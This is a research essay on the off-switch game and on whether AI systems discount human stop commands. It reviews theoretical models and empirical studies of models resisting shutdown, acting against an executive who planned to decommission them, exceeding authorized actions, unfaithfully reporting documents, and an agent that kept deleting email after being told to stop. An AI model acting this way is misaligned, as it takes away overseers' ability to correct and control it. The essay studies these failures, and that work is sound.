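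Carey's game shows that a formula that is almost right can still lead to a disaster. The correct formula and the faulty one differ by a single character and agree exactly when θ is 0, but they are 104 apart when θ is 1. Russell is obviously right that a 0.1 percent difference is tolerable if it is measured, as he measures it, by what people end up with. But a designer can only check the formula in advance, so a small difference there is not reassuring.

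### Is a prior easier to get right than a reward function?

Neth argues that the off-switch game doesn't solve the problem it was designed to solve, which was to spare designers the impossible job of writing down everything people care about. If the human's signals can be misleading, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over human preferences, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

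Designing a robot to learn human preferences is probably not as hard as specifying those preferences directly. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but writing down a method that finds it is much easier, and he doesn't think this merely moves the problem somewhere else. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule that could learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he objects that nobody knows such a rule, and that a robot running a slightly wrong one wouldn't let anybody edit it.

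A mistaken prior is also easier to correct than a mistaken reward function, as long as the prior gives the truth some chance. In the example of the two roads to work, suppose Robbie starts out believing the odds are a million to one against the road that Harriet in fact prefers. Because her orders are right 80 percent of the time, ten more orders for that road than for the other bring him to about even odds.

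The same is true of the robot with the wrong sign. Suppose it gives the correct formula a probability of one in a thousand, and thinks the human picks her orders at random one time in a hundred. At first it puts the chance that the risky action is harmful at 0.05 percent. When she orders the safe action, that rises to about 9 percent, and the robot takes the risky one anyway. When she then orders it to shut down, the chance rises to about 97 percent, and the robot shuts down without being hard-wired to do so.

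This only works if the robot also trusts her judgement. If it thinks she picks at random 30 percent of the time, the same two orders raise its probability that the formula is wrong to only about 2 percent, and it carries on. The robot can therefore wrongly ignore a shutdown order either because it rules out any error in its formula or because it thinks an error by her is more likely.

Gleave, who wrote with Freedman about the fragility of assistance games, gives a more everyday version. An AI is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you say "please no, give me chocolate", it decides you have some bias against admitting your plain tastes. If it had been less sure you loved vanilla, it might have believed you.

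Carey thinks designers can't just give every possible mistake a small probability. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values takes far too much computation. Designers will use shortcuts instead, but these would have to be free of bugs and suit situations nobody has foreseen, and anyone who could guarantee all this would have little need for an off switch.

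Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will be beneficial. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more systems, but very little can be proved from them. He grants that some assumptions in between might be just right, but doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI systems to find them.

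### How much has to work

Gleave replies to Carey that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. He thinks this is why Carey's paper didn't lead people to give up on assistance games. As far as he knows, their inventors never believed they had solved corrigibility under the conditions Carey introduced.

That is a fair defense of the original theorem, which is true under its assumptions, but a less convincing defense of relying on it for an off switch. People reach for the switch when they think something else has gone wrong, so a switch that needs everything else to work is poorly designed. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work for any switch to work. The disagreement is about how large that part should be. In the off-switch game it includes the prior, the reward function and the way the robot sorts its actions, and in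 Carey's examples a single error in any of these can be enough to disable the switch.

Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for someone to verify its code rigorously. When it received a shutdown command, it would override whatever the rest of the system was doing. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. All this should hold even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere.

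The only safeguard on the hard-wired robot in Carey's game is the override, which makes it obey a shutdown command once it receives one. The sign error still gives the robot a reason to go where no command can reach it. Verifying the override module doesn't remove that reason, because it comes from an unverified part of the robot. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe an assistance-game system that meets all the requirements, but the paper doesn't describe one.

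## Can the robot tell a mistaken stop command from a well-founded one?

Carey's faulty robot attributed the shutdown order to a rare lapse by the human. A lapse would give the robot a reason to carry on, but the other two explanations for an unexpected stop command would not: the human may want something different from what the robot thinks she wants, or she may know something the robot doesn't.

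Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a hotel booking is good for Harriet, a 5 percent chance that she dislikes this kind of hotel, and a 5 percent chance that she has heard something bad about this one. In each case, she gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If she says "stop", the chance that she made a mistake is 50 percent, and the other two explanations have a 25 percent chance each.

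Robbie could ask again. If her mistakes are independent, a second "stop" lowers the chance of a mistake to 10 percent, but the other two explanations remain equally likely, at 45 percent each. He should drop this booking in either case, but the difference matters for the next one, because he should avoid all such hotels if she dislikes them, but only this one if she has heard that it has bedbugs. Asking again also doesn't help with a mistake she makes every time, such as misreading prices in a foreign currency.

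### Opposite goals, same behavior

Watching Harriet for longer may not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a robot that can already predict what a person will do in every situation. They describe the person with a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes.

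The robot sees only the behavior, and every possible reward function fits it. The proof takes one line: whatever the reward function, pair it with a planner that ignores it and always produces the behavior the robot saw. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit anyone's behavior perfectly, and a robot that believed them would treat a stop command in very different ways:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the robot concludes from "stop" |
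|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | Perfectly | It should stop |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit | Nothing, since she doesn't care either way |
| Anything except what she does | As badly as possible | It should carry on |

Nobody would take the last two seriously as descriptions of a person, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

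Any program that writes out a correct pair can also produce the person's behavior with a short addition that applies the planner to the reward. So no correct pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The three extreme pairs are about that simple, since each consists of the behavior plus a line or two of code. A realistic account of a person has to contain more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

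Reversing a realistic account also adds almost nothing to its length, because the reversal takes only a couple of minus signs. If Harriet wants R and pursues it with planner p, she behaves exactly as she would if she wanted the opposite of R and got everything backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is more complex than the extreme ones, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account is a single character. But the reversed account doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish a person who is usually right from one who is always wrong.

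People can recognize each other's mistakes, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. The off-switch game has one built in, which is that the human tends to choose the better option. A robot can't check this just by watching the human, though it seems a sensible assumption about someone pressing an off switch.

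### What noisy choices reveal

Assuming that the human is noisily rational rules out the reversed Harriet, but it leaves a smaller ambiguity. If she approves an action with probability π, the formula for her choices can be rearranged to give:

log(π / (1 − π)) = U/β

The robot can estimate the ratio of U to β by counting how often she says yes, but it can't determine either number separately. Someone who approves a booking 73 percent of the time has a ratio of 1, so the booking could be worth 10 to a person with β = 10, or 30 to a much noisier person with β = 30.

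Economists have a more general version of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices don't uniquely determine her rewards, her beliefs about what will happen, and how much she discounts the future. If the rewards are obvious, as for a player who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, researchers can use the choices to learn about her beliefs. A robot could similarly learn how well a person judges things when it is clear what she wants.

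The robot doesn't need to separate U from β if it takes its whole belief about U from her choices. In that case, tripling its estimate of β also triples μ and σ. The robot defers when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), and both sides triple, so its decision stays the same. This is closely related to why a wrong β did no harm to the maximum-likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues.

The robot can misjudge how noisy the human's choices are when its estimate of U comes from another source. Suppose Harriet's β is 10, and Robbie has watched her approve 73 percent of a set of bookings that were each worth 10 to her. Because he relied on flattering reviews, he thinks each was worth 30, so he concludes that β is 30 and that she is three times as noisy as she really is.

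Robbie now considers a new hotel, and this time he has an accurate belief about its value, with μ = 10 and σ = 20. He should defer to anyone with a β of up to 20. These are the values of asking Harriet, compared with 10 for booking outright:

| Harriet's β | Value of asking | What Robbie should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 12.1 | Ask |
| 30 (what Robbie assumes) | 8.7 | Book without asking |

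Robbie expects that not asking will leave her 1.3 better off, but on average it leaves her 2.1 worse off. If he made the opposite error and assumed a β of 10 for someone whose β was 30, he would ask when he shouldn't, which would leave her 1.3 worse off. That loss is smaller in this example, and asking leaves her in control.

A small error in β does little harm. If the true value is 19 and Robbie assumes 21, he chooses wrongly between asking and booking, but the two are then worth almost the same.

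### Learning how people err

Designers could have the robot learn a person's biases from data instead of assuming a β. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that knows people underestimate how long things take will infer that the student wanted to finish. A robot that attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

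To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions: that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and that the person is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how they planned and worked backwards to what they wanted. An optimal planner then chose a route on that basis. The score was the reward from that route as a percentage of the maximum:

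| What the robot assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing specific, but it knows the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| Neither of the further assumptions | 2.6% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it failed almost completely without an assumption to start from, as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict.

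Shah and colleagues were not very optimistic about learning biases, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 percent and the networks that learned biases scored about 87. They concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning. But their detailed results show that the benefit far outweighed the loss when people were noisy. The exact algorithm averaged 96 percent and the best network 87 for the six types without noise, but for the six noisy types the exact algorithm averaged 48 percent and the network 92.

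Another approach is to accept that the robot's model of people is wrong and ask how much the error matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found both a bad case and a good one. In the bad case, the robot's estimate of what a person wants can be badly wrong even when its model is arbitrarily close to her behavior. They prove this by constructing a person who matches the model except for an odd tendency to take exactly the actions that appear in the robot's data.

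Real people are unlikely to make errors that mislead the robot this badly. If making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it once she already prefers it, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. The technical version of this condition is, roughly, strong log-concavity. When it holds, improving the model tightens the limit on how wrong the robot can be about the reward.

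Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's position from their flying. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the pilot changed from near-perfect to more like the real players.

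This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number. The theorem also assumes that the data would identify the right reward if the robot had the right model of the person, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It limits the error in the inferred reward function, not the consequences of acting on that function. Hong and colleagues note that some environments can amplify a small disagreement about rewards, much as the wrong sign did in Carey's game.

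A person's mistakes can help a robot learn what she wants, if the robot understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person would walk away whichever reward she preferred, so the robot would learn nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person would take the risk and head for the reward she preferred, so the robot could tell which one it was.

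### Newer attempts, and a risk of misdiagnosis

More recent work has moved from grids to language models. Developers often train these on people's choices between pairs of answers and assume the same level of rationality for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead used a second language model to flag choices that a bias had probably influenced. The training gave those choices less weight, which amounts to using a higher β for them.

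People tend to get the training questions wrong. In a famous example, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. Horter and colleagues simulated the human choices, with three biased choices for each correct one. Training a model with a fixed level of rationality reduced its share of correct answers from 42.4 percent to 1.8 percent. With the judge, the share rose to 67.6 percent.

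The method depends on how well the judge recognizes each bias. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on biases where the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, but hardly improved where the judge was right less than 55 percent of the time. The larger experiment also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its scores ran in the wrong direction. So somebody still had to decide what counted as a mistake, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

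A robot could use a similar judge to decide which stop commands to discount. It would then treat Harriet as reliable on some questions and unreliable on others, which is more realistic than using a single β. But any error by the judge could lead to an override. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model reinterprets what people said they wanted. They defend their method by saying they apply it only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational, but few stop commands will come with that kind of evidence.

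Researchers can also find a bias that isn't there. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated someone who learns from experience by exact Bayesian reasoning, then analyzed her choices with a standard psychological model of learning. The analysis wrongly indicated that she gave too much weight to good news and to evidence for what she already believed. A Bayesian learner adjusts her beliefs less as evidence accumulates, but the standard model assumed a constant learning rate, so the difference looked like bias. A robot using that model would trust her less than it should.

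People who are still learning pose a different problem, because their early choices are worse than their later ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what such a person wants. They prove guarantees for some methods and settings, and show that no guarantee is possible in others.

### Testing people instead of watching them

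*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biases cannot be detected just by watching what a person chooses. Suppose Harriet tries out hotels and returns to the ones she likes. At the best hotel, 80 percent of stays are good, but she remembers a quarter of the good stays as bad. She will behave exactly like an unbiased guest at a hotel where 60 percent of stays are good. If the same distortion applies to every hotel, an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether her memory is faulty or the hotels are worse.

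In simulations, the best classifiers were right 50.0 percent of the time, even after 800 choices. A robot that also saw how the stays had actually gone could tell the two apart, but Biechy and colleagues point out that an AI system often lacks that information.

They then let the observer interfere by forcing one option to fail repeatedly and watching whether the person gives up on it. An unbiased person soon does, while someone with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, the observer could tell the two types apart within 16 rounds if it dictated the choices, and within 27 if it waited for the person to choose the option herself. The test works because confirmation bias depends on what the person already believes. It can completely miss a fixed distortion, such as Harriet's faulty memory.

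Biechy and colleagues don't recommend doing this to people, because 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive and systems should never fabricate outcomes. If a robot ruined 16 of Harriet's holidays to find out whether to trust her, it would probably do more harm than her mistaken stops would. The researchers instead suggest low-stakes tests that people have agreed to and that use real evidence. They also warn that someone who keeps going may be right to do so.

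### What language models assume about people

Nobody sets β in a language model, but the model's predictions about people can show an implicit assumption about how rational they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict what people had chosen, using 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10.

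Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict people's choices between gambles. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. The predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational behavior, which was closer to what people had actually chosen.

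They also tested the reverse problem, in which the model sees a choice and infers what the person likes. The 47 choices were between sets of candies or sets of electric shocks. GPT-4o's inferences about the candies correlated at 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. People also tend to overestimate each other's rationality, so a model can make this mistake and still seem to understand people very well.

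Such a model is likely to defer too much to stop commands, because assuming that people are rational amounts to setting β too low. In the example with μ = 10 and σ = 20, setting β too low was the less harmful error. But the model may also mistake a slip for a preference. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o was shown that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. In every query, it concluded that they preferred the first currency, although they may just have wanted the larger number.

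These results may not describe today's models. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and without step-by-step reasoning GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rational choice. In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how language models themselves decide, using experiments designed for people. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But a model's own choices are different from what it expects of people, and neither study tested how a model interprets a command to stop.

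### A rational human who lacks a fact

So far the human's mistakes have come from noise or bias. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a perfectly rational human, but she and the robot can each see things the other can't.

In their main example, she wants to delete some files, and the robot has a piece of code that might do it. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

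| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running it is worth 0. The robot has the same three options as in the original game.

If the robot always waits, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5 on version 1.0. That averages −1, so she says no and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she says yes. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

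The robot can do better if it runs legacy code without asking her and waits only when the code is modern. She gives the same answers as before, and the average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the two can do without communicating. So even a rational human and a robot that shares her goals do best if the robot sometimes acts without asking her. When it runs legacy code on version 2.0, it does something she would have stopped if she had known about the code.

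Her answers about legacy code show why. She rejects it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it won't. She is wrong about legacy code every time, although she reasons perfectly from what she knows. She is right about modern code every time.

A robot that counted only her errors would find that half of her answers were wrong, as if she were flipping a coin. If it then treated her answers as random, it would see no benefit in asking her. It would run legacy code and gain nothing on average from modern code, for an overall payoff of 1/2. That is worse than always waiting, and it loses the benefit of her stops on version 1.0, which prevent a loss of 5 because she knows something the robot doesn't. Her apparent irrationality comes from missing a fact that the robot could supply. If it told her which kind of code it had, she would always answer correctly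 and the payoff would be 2.

### Why telling her more can make the robot ask less

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal for the robot if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, as in the original off-switch game. The robot never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Giving the human more information does not always move the robot towards waiting.

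Their counterexample has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. She says no to anything on version 1 and yes to anything on version 2. The robot does best to wait for her answer whichever type of code it has, and the average payoff is 1.

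Now she learns the full version number. On version 1.1 the two types of code average +0.5, so she starts saying yes. This helps with type B, because she now approves the +3 and still stops the −5. But for type A, she now approves the −2 and still stops the +1, so her answers, which used to prevent more harm than they caused, no longer prevent any. The robot therefore runs type A without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. If it had kept waiting for her answer on both types, the payoff would have been 7/6.

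So the extra information made her a better judge overall but a worse judge of type A code. Garber and colleagues also suggest viewing a question as a signal, since a human who knows the robot's habits can infer from being asked that the code is type B. In the warehouse example, a question likewise warned the operator of danger. The result here doesn't depend on that inference, though, because she would give the same answers without it.

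Letting the robot and the human communicate also has mixed effects. If the robot can tell her everything it knows, it can always wait. In the file-deletion game, a single message with two possible values is enough. But when there are more facts to convey than available messages, adding one message can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the robot from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra message lets the two run the code in a better set of cases, but sometimes they can only reach that set if the robot acts without waiting for her in some of those cases.

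If the human can tell the robot everything she knows, the robot doesn't need to defer to her, because it can make the decision itself without lowering the payoff. This works within the game, but it gives her no protection if the robot has misunderstood what she wants.

Giving a less sophisticated human more information can lower the payoff if she ignores what the robot's behavior reveals. The robot may then have an incentive to keep her less informed, even though it is trying to help her.

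Garber and colleagues assume that there is only one round, that asking does not reduce the payoff, and that both players know the rules. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The robot also has to know which facts the human can see. If she could see the type of code in the file-deletion game, always waiting would give a payoff of 2. A robot that wrongly assumed she couldn't would keep running legacy code without asking, for a payoff of 7/4, and would override her even though she would have answered correctly every time.

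## Do current AI systems disregard stop commands because they doubt the human?

The robots in the models above decide whether to override people by explicitly calculating how reliable the human's answers are. Developers don't build language models to play assistance games, so the theory offers only the hypothesis that when a language model carries on after a stop command, it does so because it discounts the command.

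An AI system could discount a stop command in two ways. It might think the person is mistaken, as Robbie does when it treats Harriet's "stop" as a slip. Or it might think the person wants the task finished and that the command doesn't reflect this.

The behavior alone doesn't show either. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, had a small language model choose between accepting a simulated shutdown and continuing to run. He warns that a choice to keep running doesn't show any motive for self-preservation, and it doesn't show doubt about the human either. Researchers can learn more by changing the situation, because each explanation predicts that something different will make the model stop:

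| Why the model might carry on | What should make it stop |
|---|---|
| It thinks the person is mistaken | Evidence that her judgement is good |
| It thinks she really wants the task finished | A clear statement that stopping matters more than the task |
| Training has given it a strong tendency to finish tasks | Having no task left to finish |
| It tries to preserve itself | Learning that the shutdown won't harm it |

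### Math problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. If the model still managed to answer later problems, it counted as resisting.

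*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's message also told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 clearly to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

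The user's competence didn't change between these versions, so general distrust of the user can't explain such large differences. But the results don't rule out a suspicion that the shutdown was a mistake. The added sentence also makes a mistake less likely, because someone who announces a shutdown in advance probably means it.

Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd if models weigh commands by authority, because developers train them to rank the system prompt above the user. Across all the variations, resistance despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reached as high as 97 percent.

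*Revisiting the shutdown problem* advises against reading too much into this, because the experiment used a single harmless task and the disobedience came mostly from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. The second point fits the results well when the instruction was in the user's message, but less well when it was in the system prompt, where the models generally obeyed less.

### Was the notice part of the puzzle?

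Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test and read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. Saving its work first counted as a failure. They ran 1,000 trials of each version:

| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
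|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model should comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means being wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown, and the notice comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 trials of each.

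Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the instructions were ambiguous because the user had asked for two conflicting things without making clear which took priority. This is close to the second kind of discounting, in which the model infers that the person really wants the task finished.

The model's reasoning supports this. In 33 percent of the trials where it didn't comply, its reasoning raised doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. That is about 310 of every thousand trials. When the user had warned it about the notice, it failed to comply much less often, but 89 percent of those failures involved such doubts, or about 140 of every thousand trials. In these cases the model doubted that the notice was a genuine command, much as Neth's robot might suspect a misleading signal, rather than doubting the user's judgement.

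A commenter on the post still found the behavior strange, and compared it to hiding your pen after the person setting a quiz has told you to let someone take it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice there announced that taking the key would end the game early, you might assume the puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

Some apparent resistance was confusion about how to comply. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also specified what it should do. This may be part of why they worked better than the instructions from Schlatter and colleagues, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tested.

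Neither team attributes the behavior to a survival instinct. But another commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is behaving as Omohundro predicted, and that an explicit instruction suppresses the behavior only in that one case. The researcher replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. I think both points hold, though only the commenter's worry applies when nobody has thought to write the instruction.

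### Stopping halfway

A tendency to finish tasks would explain why the models complied once the math was done. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the same idea with agents running a routine, read-only check of a server. After its first or second command, an agent received a message that the operator had halted the work.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. In half the trials, the instruction to halt appeared at the end of a command's output, and neither model mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the models acknowledged it every time, but only after finishing the check, sometimes with an apology.

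The same models behaved differently when the server displayed a notice banning automated access before they started a task. GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. If the models had discounted the halt because they doubted the operator, they would probably have discounted the ban too. The comparison isn't clean, because the wording and delivery differed, but it favors Munirathinam's explanation that the models were driven to complete what they had begun.

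Not every model behaves this way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the server check. On a separate simulated task, it stopped in all 20 trials, while five other models together stopped in 8 of 100.

Agents also fail to stop when no human has given a stop command for them to doubt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage data analyses, some of which they should abandon because a prerequisite has failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 23 percent of those cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as completing the task, this rose to 79 percent, but the model's accuracy at continuing when it should fell from 82 to 67 percent.

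Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. *DMAIC-Bench* concludes that a bias towards completion can't be the only cause. But the test changed only the instructions, so a habit learned in training could still have contributed.

Training can produce shutdown resistance in less obvious ways. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training data that causes unrelated behavior. They found 6,575 such datasets across eight target behaviors, one of which was resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets could predict the side effect only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model could therefore resist shutdown even if its developers never rewarded anything that looks like resistance. The result doesn't show how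 often this happens by accident, because Ye and colleagues were looking for these datasets.

### Self-preservation, or distrust of the person in charge?

The threat of being wiped and replaced did not make Gemini, o3 and o4-mini comply less often, though it should have if they valued their own survival. Similarly, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts no longer stressed the model's goals.

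The same article describes tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of another model with which it had a history of good interactions. The prompts didn't stress any goal and Gemini wasn't protecting itself, so neither task pressure nor self-preservation explains the behavior well. Gemini may have judged that the shutdown was wrong, but it could also have been imitating loyalty in human writing.

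Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment comes closest to showing doubt about a person. In a simulated company that planned to decommission them, leading models took harmful action against the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs, according to the summary in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

In one variation, most models still acted against the executive even though they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same aims. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, the models mostly argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some doubted the executive's description of the new system, and others distrusted him because he was having an affair.

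The models judged that the executive was wrong about what is good for the company or that his word was unreliable, which fits the hypothesis. But they also wrote that self-preservation was critical, and Anthropic thought several causes may have combined, including suspicion of the whole setup. The scenario also gave the models a reason to distrust the executive by including his affair. Running it again with a trustworthy executive would show whether distrust affected what the models did or was only a reason they cited.

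Such scenarios put models under unusual pressure. Perez contrasts them with a 2026 benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of 15.8 percent, among the lowest for any kind of misbehavior tested. Minimizing effort was more common, at 26 percent, which counts slightly against the idea that models are simply determined to finish their work.

### When the user really is wrong

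*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that five models repairing computer code, including GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5, did worse when given a wrong diagnosis of the fault than when they relied on their own analysis. Yet when asked separately whether the diagnosis identified the real cause, they overwhelmingly answered that it didn't. This is the reverse of what we would expect if noticing a user's error made a model less likely to follow the instruction.

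A model can recognize a mistake when asked and still act on it. Too much trust in people could explain this, and Liu and colleagues found that language models tend to assume people are more rational than they are. But a model that follows a bad repair instruction can carry on with its task, while obeying a stop command ends the task.

A model may also override an instruction for a reason unrelated to the user's competence, such as an objection to the material. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that had to report what a document stated. In some cases GPT-4o, told to report only the document's contents, reported the exact opposite without saying so. In another example, a model's reasoning identified the document as fabricated propaganda, and its summary was then unfaithful. The model doubted the document, and the user who asked for an accurate summary may well have known it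 was propaganda.

Agents sometimes doubt the human too little. Perez describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrative control to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Acting without asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can also override a person by never giving her the choice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured a similar behavior in 6,864 runs with four models. For example, a user might ask which emails to delete, and the agent might delete some itself. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

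A robot that weighed the stakes would be more careful when an unauthorized action could do harm. The agents were only slightly more careful, overstepping on matched tasks in 17.9 percent of runs when the action was directly harmful and 20.8 percent when it wasn't. More reasoning effort also made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't, though this doesn't prove that consulting was the cause.

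### The inbox that wouldn't stop emptying

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, reported that an agent had kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts. She had asked it for suggestions and told it not to act until she approved. From 6:01 to 6:03 p.m. she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued, and she had to run to the computer to end them. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot.

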